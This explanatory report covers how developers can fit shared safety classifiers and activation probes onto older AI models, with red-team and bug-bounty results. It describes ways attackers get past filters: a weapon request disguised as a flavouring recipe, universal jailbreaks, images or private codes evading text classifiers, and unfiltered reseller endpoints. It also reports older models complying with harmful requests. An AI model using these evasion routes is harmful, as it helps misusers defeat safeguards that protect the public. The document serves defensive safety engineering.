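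In this example with invented scores, the small classifier escalates anything above 0.1 and the large one blocks anything above 0.6. A student asks an older model why armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War when it also disinfects swimming pools. The small classifier scores the question 0.3 because it mentions a weapon, so the large one checks it. Chlorine is not on Schedule 1, and the constitution permits very basic information about chemical weapons, so the large classifier gives a score of 0.05 and the model starts to answer. Both classifiers can still check the answer as the model writes it, but nothing in it scores above 0.6, so the student gets the full answer.

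Another user asks the same model directly how to make a nerve agent. Both classifiers score the request above 0.9, so the system blocks it before the older model, which might have complied, writes anything.

The person tries again, this time asking for a "recipe" in which each chemical has the name of a flavouring. The request scores only 0.08 on the small classifier, so it reaches the model, which starts to answer. A few lines later, the recipe begins to resemble a laboratory procedure, and the small classifier's score rises to 0.4. The large classifier then scores the request and the partial answer together at 0.8, and the system stops the stream. The person keeps the lines already on the screen. If the small classifier's score had stayed below 0.1, the person would have received the whole answer.

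### Classifiers that read the policy each time

A constitutional classifier learns from examples based on the rules in its constitution and is never given the constitution itself, so changing a rule means producing new examples and training again. Anthropic says that teaching its biology classifiers what is in and out of scope takes time and repeated adjustment.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative in the form of two models, which anyone can download, that receive a written policy along with the text to classify. They reason about how the policy applies and then return a decision. A developer can change what they block by editing the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends including definitions, descriptions of what does and doesn't break the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. A policy of about 10,000 tokens can work,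 but OpenAI's early tests suggest that 400 to 600 is best.

A classifier that applies a written policy could suit a retrofit because older models have different weak spots. GPT-5.1, for example, is weak on hate. A developer keeping GPT-5.1 online could write a policy on hate and apply it only to that model's traffic. With a conventional classifier, the developer would first have to collect or generate training examples.

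A classifier that reads the policy each time may still misapply it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models had to judge each text under several policies at once.

| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
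| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole result count as wrong. With ten policies, a model that got each label right 92.6% of the time, independently, would score about 46%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. It acknowledges that adding policies makes the models slightly less accurate, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

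Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses a cascade of its own. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first check whether a text is on the relevant topic, and Safety Reasoner reviews only the texts that are. Anthropic's small classifier instead checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. Filtering by topic is an easier task, but it would probably send far more ordinary biology homework for review. OpenAI sometimes lets the answer start before Safety Reasoner has finished and intervenes afterwards if needed. This avoids a delay, but the user may see part of a harmful answer.

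Researchers have since tried to make policy-reading classifiers faster and more faithful to the policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that receives a text and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. It writes no reasoning. Its score is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ measure how strongly the model favours each word as its next one. A score above 0.5 counts as a yes, and changing the rule means asking a different question.

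A classifier might also apply a general notion of harm instead of the policy. The training method in *AdaGuard* (2026) addresses this by pairing the same interaction with altered policies, for example with a permission removed or an exception added. The correct verdict can change with the policy, so the model can't rely on the interaction alone.

Sandoval and Topcu leave the existing classifier unchanged and add a small component that estimates when the classifier's verdict conflicts with the developer's policy (*Regime-Conditional Verification*, 2026). It then reverses the verdicts most likely to be wrong. In their best test, it caught 81% of the unsafe content that the original classifier had missed. The component uses the classifier's internal state but needs nothing from inside the model that wrote the answer.

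### Why several models can share a classifier

All the classifiers above judge text, and text has the same form whichever model produced it. OpenAI even suggests using gpt-oss-safeguard on posts that people write, such as video game forum posts about cheating. A developer can run a classifier as a separate service and send it the traffic from each endpoint, including those serving old models designed very differently from current ones. An improvement to the classifier then reaches every endpoint that uses it.

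In its tests, Anthropic regularly used classifiers built from one model to guard another. Sharma and colleagues used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, classifiers built from the same Haiku model guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The large classifier in the cascade guarded Opus 4 and was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released about five months after Opus 4. This is the closest of these tests to a retrofit, although the model on an old endpoint may be years older than its classifier.

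Sharing is therefore technically possible, but these tests are weaker evidence that a shared classifier works equally well on every model. The model changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 at the same time as the classifier changed to an exchange classifier, so the results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that the change of model mattered much, because they think the system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier's strength. If they are right, that is encouraging for a retrofit, but both models were recent and had Anthropic's refusal training.

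Anthropic's latest published design is also harder to share, because it replaces the small classifier at the front of the cascade with a probe that depends on the internal activations of the model it guards.

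## Fitting shared classifiers to an older model

A developer can reuse some of its newest filters unchanged on an old model but has to rebuild others. This depends mostly on whether the filter reads text or *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a token.

| Part of the newer model's filters | Does it work on an older model? | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
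| Text classifier | Yes | Test it on the older model's traffic |
| Labelled training examples | Yes | Run them through the older model to collect its activations |
| Probe | No | Train a new one or do without |
| Rule for combining the probe and the classifier | Only with a new probe | Refit the weights |
| Threshold | Sometimes | Measure false refusals and adjust |

### How a probe works

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the activations from every layer at token $t$ into one long list, $\psi_t$. It then calculates

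$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

where $W$ holds one weight for each number in the list and $b$ is a constant. The result, $z_t$, is called a logit, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%. The calculation can be this simple because the guarded model has already done the work of interpreting the text.

A single odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless answer, so the researchers smooth the scores. During training, they average the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

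$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

When the system is guarding a live model, it uses a running average instead, because this requires storing only one number per conversation:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$$

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues got their best early results with $\alpha = 0.5$ on a similar probe. At that setting, one token with a logit of 4 after a run of zeros raises the average to 2, and three such tokens in a row raise it to 3.5.

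The probe's training also deals with the problem of harmless openings that score too high. It gives each token's penalty a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

If the smoothed logits at two points in an answer are −4 and 3, the second point gets 99.9% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring a list of ordinary glassware as harmless, even if the answer later becomes a weapons recipe. In a harmless answer, a high score at any point gets most of the weight, which teaches the probe to avoid false alarms.

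Anthropic's production design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the answer would continue. The probe carries slightly more than half the weight in this score, so removing it would affect the final decision as well as which exchanges get a second check. The researchers found that combining the probe and the text classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

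### Why an older model needs its own probe

A trained probe fits only one model. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, $W$ contains 188,416 weights. An older model with fewer layers produces fewer activations, so the calculation can't run. If both models have the same dimensions, the calculation runs but the result is probably meaningless, because each model learns during training to represent concepts differently. The 500th activation might rise with talk of poisons in one model and with French grammar in the other.

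The developer has the older model's weights, so it can train a new probe. It would run its existing labelled examples through the older model, record the activations and fit $W$ and $b$. Anthropic's researchers needed only about a quarter of their examples to fit a probe, and labels from a text classifier worked about as well as the original ones. The developer would also have to change the software that runs the older model so that it passes activations to the probe.

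It is unclear how well a probe would work on a much older model. The probe relies on the guarded model's understanding of the text, and an older model may not recognise a disguised request that a newer text classifier would catch. But if the model can't understand the request, it probably can't answer it usefully either.

The design of the probe also matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only the user's input, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini. They also tested ordinary language models prompted to classify the text.

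| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The long prompts contained whole code repositories, with a short harmful request before, after or between them. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens hides the request, so the selected probe takes the highest weighted average over any 10 consecutive tokens. The researchers trained it only on shorter prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A developer could reuse this design on an older model, but not the trained weights. If the older model accepts only short prompts, the problem of requests hidden in long prompts largely disappears.

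The developer can also skip the probe and use only text classifiers, as in Anthropic's earlier cascade. This costs more to run but may sacrifice little protection. Testers paid to attack Anthropic's systems found five serious weaknesses in the text-only cascade in 569,000 queries, and one in the production design in 198,000. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 on average, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to attack. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text had a weighted error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, with wide uncertainty.

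A developer could run the old endpoint's text through its newest model just to use that model's probe. That would usually remove the reason for using a probe, which takes little compute only when the model has to process the text anyway.

### When a model's activations change

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in a model's internal numbers affect a classifier that reads them. For each of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, they recorded an *embedding*, a list of numbers from inside a small Qwen model. They trained a linear classifier on these embeddings, then added noise to the test embeddings to imitate a model update.

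The researchers measured *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. At a noise setting of only 0.02, ROC-AUC fell from about 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes. A developer that monitored only the confidence scores might not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

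The experiment is weak evidence about real updates because the researchers never compared two versions of a model. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. The size of the noise is also hard to interpret. The paper describes a setting of 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1°, but its formula adds separate noise in each of 896 dimensions, for a total length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$. Since the original embedding has length 1, the turn would be about 31°.

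The paper also reports that ROC-AUC collapsed in one version of the test where the researchers shifted every embedding in the same direction. This is puzzling because ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores order the comments. With a linear classifier, the shift adds the same amount to every score, apart from a small effect of rescaling, so the order should barely change.

Different models encode information differently internally, so there is a case against moving a probe between them even without this paper. The paper's more useful lesson is that a developer needs labelled test examples to find out whether a probe still works.

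A model still under development may need a new probe with each version, but an old snapshot can keep the same one because its weights don't change. The developer should still retest the probe after compressing the old model to save memory, because compression can slightly alter the activations.

### Setting the threshold

A text classifier works on the older model immediately, but its threshold may not suit that model's traffic. Developers usually choose a threshold by measuring how many harmless exchanges score above it. Anthropic's researchers set theirs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, two systems with thresholds set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of requests, a nearly twofold difference.

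Google DeepMind instead chose the threshold $\tau$ that minimised a weighted average of several error rates:

$$L(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on test set $i$. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. With these weights, a drop of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on one set of ordinary requests offsets a rise of one percentage point in missed attacks on another set. A developer guarding an older model with weak refusals might give missed attacks more weight.

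False alarm rates can vary greatly with the subject. At the same threshold, Google DeepMind's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security.

An old endpoint can therefore have many more false refusals than a new one with the same classifier and threshold. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of harmless biology requests and no other harmless requests. It would block few harmless requests to a new model whose users mostly want help with everyday writing, but a larger share of those to an old model whose remaining customers include several biology homework apps.

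| | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests per day | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share about biology | 1% | 10% |
| False refusals per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| False refusal rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The developer could raise the threshold on the old endpoint until its false refusal rate falls to 0.05%, the same as the new endpoint's, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests. Suppose the share it misses rises from 5% to 20%. If the old model complies with 40% of the harmful requests that reach it, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer would rise from 2% to 8%.

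Training the classifier on more harmless biology questions might reduce false refusals without this loss, and would help every endpoint that shares it. The developer could also set a higher threshold only for apps whose owners it has vetted, or accept the higher rate and send flagged requests to a newer model.

Measuring such low rates requires a lot of traffic. In 10,000 harmless requests, a rate of 0.05% would produce five false refusals on average. If the developer observed five, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.12%. With 100 false refusals in 200,000 requests, the range narrows to about 0.04–0.06%. An old endpoint that receives only 10,000 requests a day would need 20 days to collect 200,000.

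### Differences in how customers reach the model

Current classifiers are usually designed for conversations between a user and an assistant. Some older endpoints instead take any text and continue it. In June 2026, OpenAI still listed several of these completion endpoints in its retirement schedule, including gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and a completions version of GPT-4.

To use an exchange classifier on such an endpoint, the developer can present the customer's text as the request and the model's continuation as the answer. But the customer may have already written part of the answer. For example, the prompt might end after step three of a dangerous procedure, leaving the model to write step four. An output filter that receives only step four may miss the danger. Anthropic's early training data included examples in which the user had written the start of the model's answer, but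 a developer would still need to test its filters on text that doesn't look like a conversation.

Customers' *fine-tuned variants* are harder to monitor with probes than with text classifiers. Each variant has different weights, so a probe trained on the original model may work less well on it. The developer could test the probe on each variant, but that might be impractical if there are thousands. Using only text classifiers would be simpler, but they can also fail, for example if a customer trains a model to answer in a private code that the classifiers weren't trained on.

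The number of variants may at least stop growing. OpenAI planned to end new training for its remaining fine-tuning customers on January 6, 2027. A developer that did the same would have a fixed list of variants to check.

Text classifiers also can't read a request inside a picture or a sound recording. Microsoft filters only the text that customers exchange with two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, although both accept images. A photograph of a written request would get past the input filter, and only the output filter could stop a harmful answer. Microsoft also exempts audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, according to its *Content filtering overview*. A developer could convert speech and any writing in images to text before filtering, but that text would miss harm that depends on the picture itself, as when a user sends a photograph of laboratory equipment and asks "What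 should I do next?"

Filters can be weaker in some languages than in others. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) tested five safety classifiers in 18 languages and found differences between languages, but also problems in the test sets. Microsoft advertises support for more than 100 languages in *Azure AI Content Safety*, but that doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. If an old endpoint's remaining customers are mostly in one country, the developer should measure errors in their language instead of relying on an overall average.

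Cloud resellers can add another gap if they run the model themselves. The developer then has to persuade the reseller to install the filter and keep it up to date. Otherwise, misusers could avoid the filter by going to the reseller. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude models available through Microsoft's service, even those on Microsoft's computers, and its safety systems can flag content there for review. Anthropic could presumably add a new filter there itself.

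### How Microsoft and Google filter models of different ages

Microsoft already does something close to sharing classifiers. By default, it applies the same filter settings to the text models in its Foundry catalogue, which come from several developers. The filters block hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm of at least medium severity in both requests and answers, and another classifier checks requests for jailbreaks. GPT-4 Turbo has the same settings for these harms as the newer GPT-4o. Customers can also create one filter configuration and attach it to several models, according to Microsoft's setup instructions.

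These filters are broad, but they are not designed for the harms that worry developers most. They have no separate category for biological weapons or cyberattacks, though the violence category includes weapons. A misuser who controls a customer account could also avoid them easily. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains that customers can switch off the filters on individual serverless endpoints, where Microsoft manages the servers. The filters on these endpoints also don't run automatically if the customer calls the model through an API other than Microsoft's Model Inference API. Microsoft's documentation shows that sharing filters across many models is practical, but gives no results on whether they protect each model equally well.

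Google has relaxed its default filters for newer Gemini models. In July 2024, it blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default on the Gemini API. By November 2025, it had stopped blocking by default on its newer stable models, while most categories on other models kept the stricter setting. The October 2026 version of Google's *Safety settings* lists the default as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and explains that extra filters are off because of "the model's inherent safety".

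Google's reasoning fits the case for a retrofit, since an older model that behaves less safely needs external filters more. But the filter settings are only defaults, which customers can lower. The adjustable categories include harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, so, like Microsoft's, they are broader than a classifier for biological weapons.

*Safety and content filters*, from Google's cloud division, explains that the company does not update the adjustable filters on models it has already released, which is the opposite of how a shared classifier works. The scoring method can also differ between models. By default, Google considers only the probability of harm for models older than Gemini 1.5, but also considers its severity for later ones. Customers benefit from stable behaviour, but those using an old model don't benefit when Google improves the filter for a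 new one.

According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, all Gemini models also have protections that customers can't switch off against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These might provide more of what a retrofit needs, but the guide doesn't explain how they work or whether Google updates them for older models.

### Carrying out a retrofit

No developer appears to have published a full procedure for a retrofit. The following sequence combines the practices above with some common-sense precautions.

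The developer starts by listing every way to reach the old model, since some can be easy to miss. OpenAI's June 2026 schedule lists four names for one 2023 version of GPT-4, two of them for plain completions, and has a separate entry for fine-tuned GPT-4 models. If the developer leaves even one name unfiltered, misusers can use that one. The inventory should also record which endpoints accept images or audio, which languages customers use and which resellers offer the model.

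Next, the developer connects each endpoint to the classifier and tests the connection. The classifier must receive the full request, including any instructions from the app's owner, and the system must stop flagged answers immediately. The developer must also decide what customers' software will receive when the classifier blocks something. An old app may treat an unfamiliar error as a temporary fault and keep sending the same request, which could look like repeated misuse.

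The developer then tests the classifier on real traffic in a *shadow run*, where it scores every exchange but blocks nothing. Anthropic ran its production design this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and the classifier flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes any real misuse, so it isn't exactly a false refusal rate. To estimate false refusals, the developer has to review a sample of the flagged exchanges and decide which were harmless. Harmful answers still reach users during the run unless existing filters stop them, so the developer may want to block exchanges with the very highest scores from the start.

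The developer can now calibrate the thresholds for each endpoint. Harmful requests are too rare in ordinary traffic to measure how many the filter misses, so the developer also needs a set of known attacks with the old model's answers. If the developer has trained a new probe, it must also choose new weights for combining the scores. The 0.55 and 0.45 in Anthropic's rule suit one particular pair of classifiers, and a new probe's logits might typically be twice as large.

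Good results on known attacks may not last, because real attackers adapt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that they had not tested their probes against people attacking the probes directly. The developer therefore needs *red-teamers*, people who try to break the safeguards, to attack the old model while its new filters are running. Giving them the same questions and the same amount of time on the newer model would show whether the filtered old model is easier to misuse.

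The grading rule can distort this comparison. Anthropic's researchers count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many checklist criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Suppose that, without safeguards, the newer model meets 16 criteria and the older one meets 6. An answer that meets 4 would count as harmful on the older model, where the threshold is 3, but not on the newer one, where it is 8. Using the newer model's threshold for both would keep the older model from looking more dangerous simply because it is less capable.

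Once the results are good enough, the developer can start blocking, perhaps on a small share of traffic first. Customers need advance notice of the change.

Later updates to the shared classifier can also make it perform worse on an old endpoint. An update that reduces false refusals on the newest model might increase them on the biology homework apps. Sandoval and Topcu propose a check that would help. After traffic changes, the developer tests a proposed update on examples that it didn't use for training or calibration. It accepts the update only if the share of harmful content caught and the share of harmless content blocked both stay within limits set in advance. If no update passes after a fixed amount of further labelling, the developer retrains the classifier. The developer of a shared classifier would need to run this check on each endpoint's own traffic, including the old endpoints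 that few customers still use.

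## How much of the gap the classifiers close

Even a filter well suited to an old endpoint will miss some harmful answers, and it has more to catch when the model refuses less often. The most direct evidence on how much refusals still matter once a filter is in place comes from a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran a set of attacks on a model with no safeguards, then repeated them after adding each layer of protection.

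### Adding one layer at a time

The attacks came from Anthropic's bug bounty, in which 183 active participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers took a random 10% of the participants' prompts and graded the answers with their usual checklist. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as a helpful-only model's answer.

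| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Successes per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% | 160 |
| Refusal training | About 14% | 140 |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% | 20 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 5 |

Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model. The two classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest.

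The classifiers in the last two rows almost certainly guarded the refusal-trained model. The paper presents each layer as an addition to the one before, and the classifiers also guarded ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the bounty. If they had guarded the helpful-only model instead, 0.5% would be the success rate without any refusal training, which would strengthen the case for a retrofit.

### Taking refusal training away

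Sharma and colleagues give no figure for a helpful-only model behind both classifiers, which would be the extreme case of a retrofit. A simple estimate assumes that the layers fail independently, so that the classifiers miss the same share of harmful answers with or without refusal training. That share is $0.5/14$, or about 3.6%. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 16% of the prompts, so the success rate behind both classifiers would be

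$$16\% \times \frac{0.5}{14} \approx 0.57\%$$

Removing refusal training altogether would then add less than one successful attack per 1,000 prompts.

The layers may not fail independently, but the same figures limit how wrong the estimate can be. Refusal training stopped about 20 of the 160 attacks that worked on the helpful-only model, so the result depends on how many of those 20 the classifiers would have missed.

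| Share of the 20 that the classifiers miss | Successes per 1,000 prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3.6%, the same as for the other attacks | 5.7 | 0.57% |
| All | 25 | 2.5% |

Even the worst case is far below the 14% for refusal training without classifiers. This calculation still assumes that the classifiers do equally well on the two models' answers to the other 140 prompts.

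The low end of the range seems more likely. Both the model and the classifiers can easily recognise an undisguised request for a nerve agent, and both may miss a well-disguised one. If so, the attacks that refusal training stopped were mostly obvious ones, and the classifiers would catch nearly all of them. The rate would move towards 2.5% only if refusal training tended to stop the attacks that the classifiers miss. That could happen with harmful requests outside the classifiers' rules, since refusal training usually covers more subjects.

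Refusal training is therefore easier to do without when it fails on the same attacks as the classifiers. This overlap also means that a developer who multiplies results from separate tests will underestimate how many attacks succeed. Multiplying a 40% compliance rate by a 5% miss rate gives 2%, as in the earlier example, but if the old model answers every attack that the classifiers miss, the true rate is 5%.

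### Why the estimate may not fit an older model

Refusal training looks weak in this experiment partly because the prompts came from participants who were attacking a model that already had it. They had a reason to drop prompts that the model refused. The model would more often refuse someone who simply asks for a weapons recipe, so the small drop from 16% to 14% is a poor guide to the gap between an old model and a new one.

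That gap can be much wider. In NBC News' tests, one jailbreak worked on o4-mini 93% of the time and failed all 20 times on GPT-5. If classifiers missed 3.6% of harmful answers, the jailbreak would still work on o4-mini about 3.3% of the time. The classifiers would block most of the harmful answers, but o4-mini would remain easier to misuse than GPT-5.

Participants also reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, sometimes so much that they were asking for something else. Sharma and colleagues think this is why even the helpful-only model gave harmful answers to just 16% of the prompts. The other 84% are of little use for measuring any safeguard, because they failed without one.

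The classifiers also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far more than a commercial service could tolerate. An improved version refused about 1.74% and let through even fewer of the same attacks. However, the participants had written those attacks against the earlier version and might have found different weaknesses in the new one.

Finally, a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet represents a model with weak refusals well, but it is a poor substitute for an older one. It has as much knowledge as the refusal-trained version and a similar writing style. A model from two years earlier might give vaguer or clumsier answers, which could be either easier or harder for classifiers to recognise.

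### Attacks chosen because they work

Sharma and colleagues also tested their improved method on 5,681 *held-out* prompts about chemical weapons, built with attack techniques that they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. Without classifiers, 86% of these prompts succeeded against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With both classifiers, 4.4% did, according to Anthropic.

Refusal training let 14% of the attacks succeed in the layer-by-layer test. In the held-out test, it stopped 14% and let the other 86% succeed.

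The starting rates differ so much because the researchers had removed held-out prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The remaining prompts therefore succeeded nearly 100% of the time against a model without safeguards, compared with 16% in the layer-by-layer test. Dividing the layer-by-layer results by 16% puts the two tests on a similar scale.

| Protection | Layer-by-layer test, rescaled | Held-out test |
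|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Close to 100% |
| Refusal training | 87.5% | 86% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The agreement is striking, but some of it may be luck, because the held-out test used different classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Its grading rule was also looser, since an answer could count as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in helpful-only answers.

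Under the same independence assumption, removing refusal training would raise the success rate on the held-out test from 4.4% to about 5.1%. The worst case is less reassuring than before. Refusal training stopped 14 in every 100 of these prompts, and if the classifiers missed all 14, the rate would reach 18.4%.

The thousands of prompts also covered a narrow range, because they were all variations of ten questions. During the bounty, participants got at least half-detailed answers to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. A different choice of questions could change the results considerably.

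The output classifier unexpectedly did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suspect that many of the unfamiliar attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. An older model that struggles to follow a complicated jailbreak might also write worse answers, and these might be easier to filter.

### What persistent attackers found

A fixed set of prompts does not test how well the classifiers hold up against attackers who learn from their failures. The bounty participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype and submitted 113 reports. None of their jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. No report had fully detailed answers to more than five questions.

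The classifiers did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic counted 339 participants who answered at least one of its eight questions, over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real misuser would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a developer could have updated them.

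In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a longer series of attacks on four systems. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers that pass the same half-score rule on more than five of eight CBRN questions.

| Filters | Model behind them | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
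| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered every question |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 hours, for the one that answered every question |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33 hours on average |
| Production design with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 30 hours |

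The attack on the production design did not get answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail, and testers found no jailbreak that did. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system and averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so software probably generated many of the attempts. For a misuser working by hand, the 30 hours it took to find the vulnerability may be more informative than the rate per attempt.

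The counts are too small to rank the later designs, but they provide somewhat better evidence that separate classifiers are weaker than all of them. If all four systems were equally hard to break, the separate classifiers would account for 13 or more of the 21 findings only about one time in 22.

For the two later systems, the cascade and the production design, the researchers also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the low rates for those systems may understate the improvement.

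Bounties can also miss jailbreaks that specialists would find. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Across these tests, successful attacks generally made harmful content look harmless to the classifiers.

### How much the guarded model matters

The four systems protected three different models, so the comparison relies on the assumption that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues hold this view based on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues.

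The layer-by-layer test supports part of this claim. Refusal training lowered the attack success rate by two percentage points, and the classifiers lowered it by another 13.5 points. These figures depend on the order of the layers, because the classifiers were applied only to attacks that got past refusal training. The classifiers still stopped far more attacks, so changing the order would probably not reverse the conclusion for these prompts.

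The test shows that classifiers can matter more than refusal training on one model. It doesn't show that the model hardly matters, because it did not compare different generations of models behind the same classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest that training models to resist disguised requests could make the whole system stronger, which would make little sense if only the classifier mattered.

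The model's ability matters as well as its willingness to refuse. When a jailbreak disguises the request, an older model may lose even more of its ability than Claude Opus 4 did, which would make a successful attack less useful to the attacker.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to connect individual answers to a finished weapon. It treats the work as a series of steps, all of which must succeed. An attacker with a fully detailed answer completes a step 95% of the time, and one with a half-detailed answer 50% of the time. Going by the best participant in the bounty, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

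$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

For a ten-step process, the chance of success is $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using a model without safeguards.

Small differences between models add up in this calculation. If an older model's weaker refusals let the attacker get full detail on 70% of steps, the chance of finishing would rise from 7% to about 13%. But if the older model also knew less, so that its detailed answers led to success only 80% of the time, the chance would fall to about 3%. The 70% and 80% are invented, and the researchers describe their own figures as illustrative. Real steps vary in difficulty, and someone who gets a bad answer can often notice the mistake and ask again.

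### Independent tests on old and new models

The closest test to a retrofit comes from outside the companies that build these systems. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, put the same publicly available filters in front of older and newer models. The two older models were a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, a small open model from 2023.

The tests used five types of jailbreak and 100 harmful goals from a public collection. A jailbreak counted as succeeding on a goal if any attempt worked within a fixed limit, which ranged from 5 to 80 attempts depending on the jailbreak. Without filters, the five jailbreaks succeeded on about 96% of goals on both older models. They succeeded on an average of 28% on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March 2026, but the newer models were tested on a different set of 200 goals.

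The table gives the average percentage by which each combination of filters reduced the success of the five jailbreaks.

| Protection | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder in the prompt and three output filters | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two smaller input filters | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

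The filters removed a similar share of successful attacks from old and new models. This is the best available evidence for assuming that $f$, the share of harmful answers that the filters miss, is roughly the same for both.

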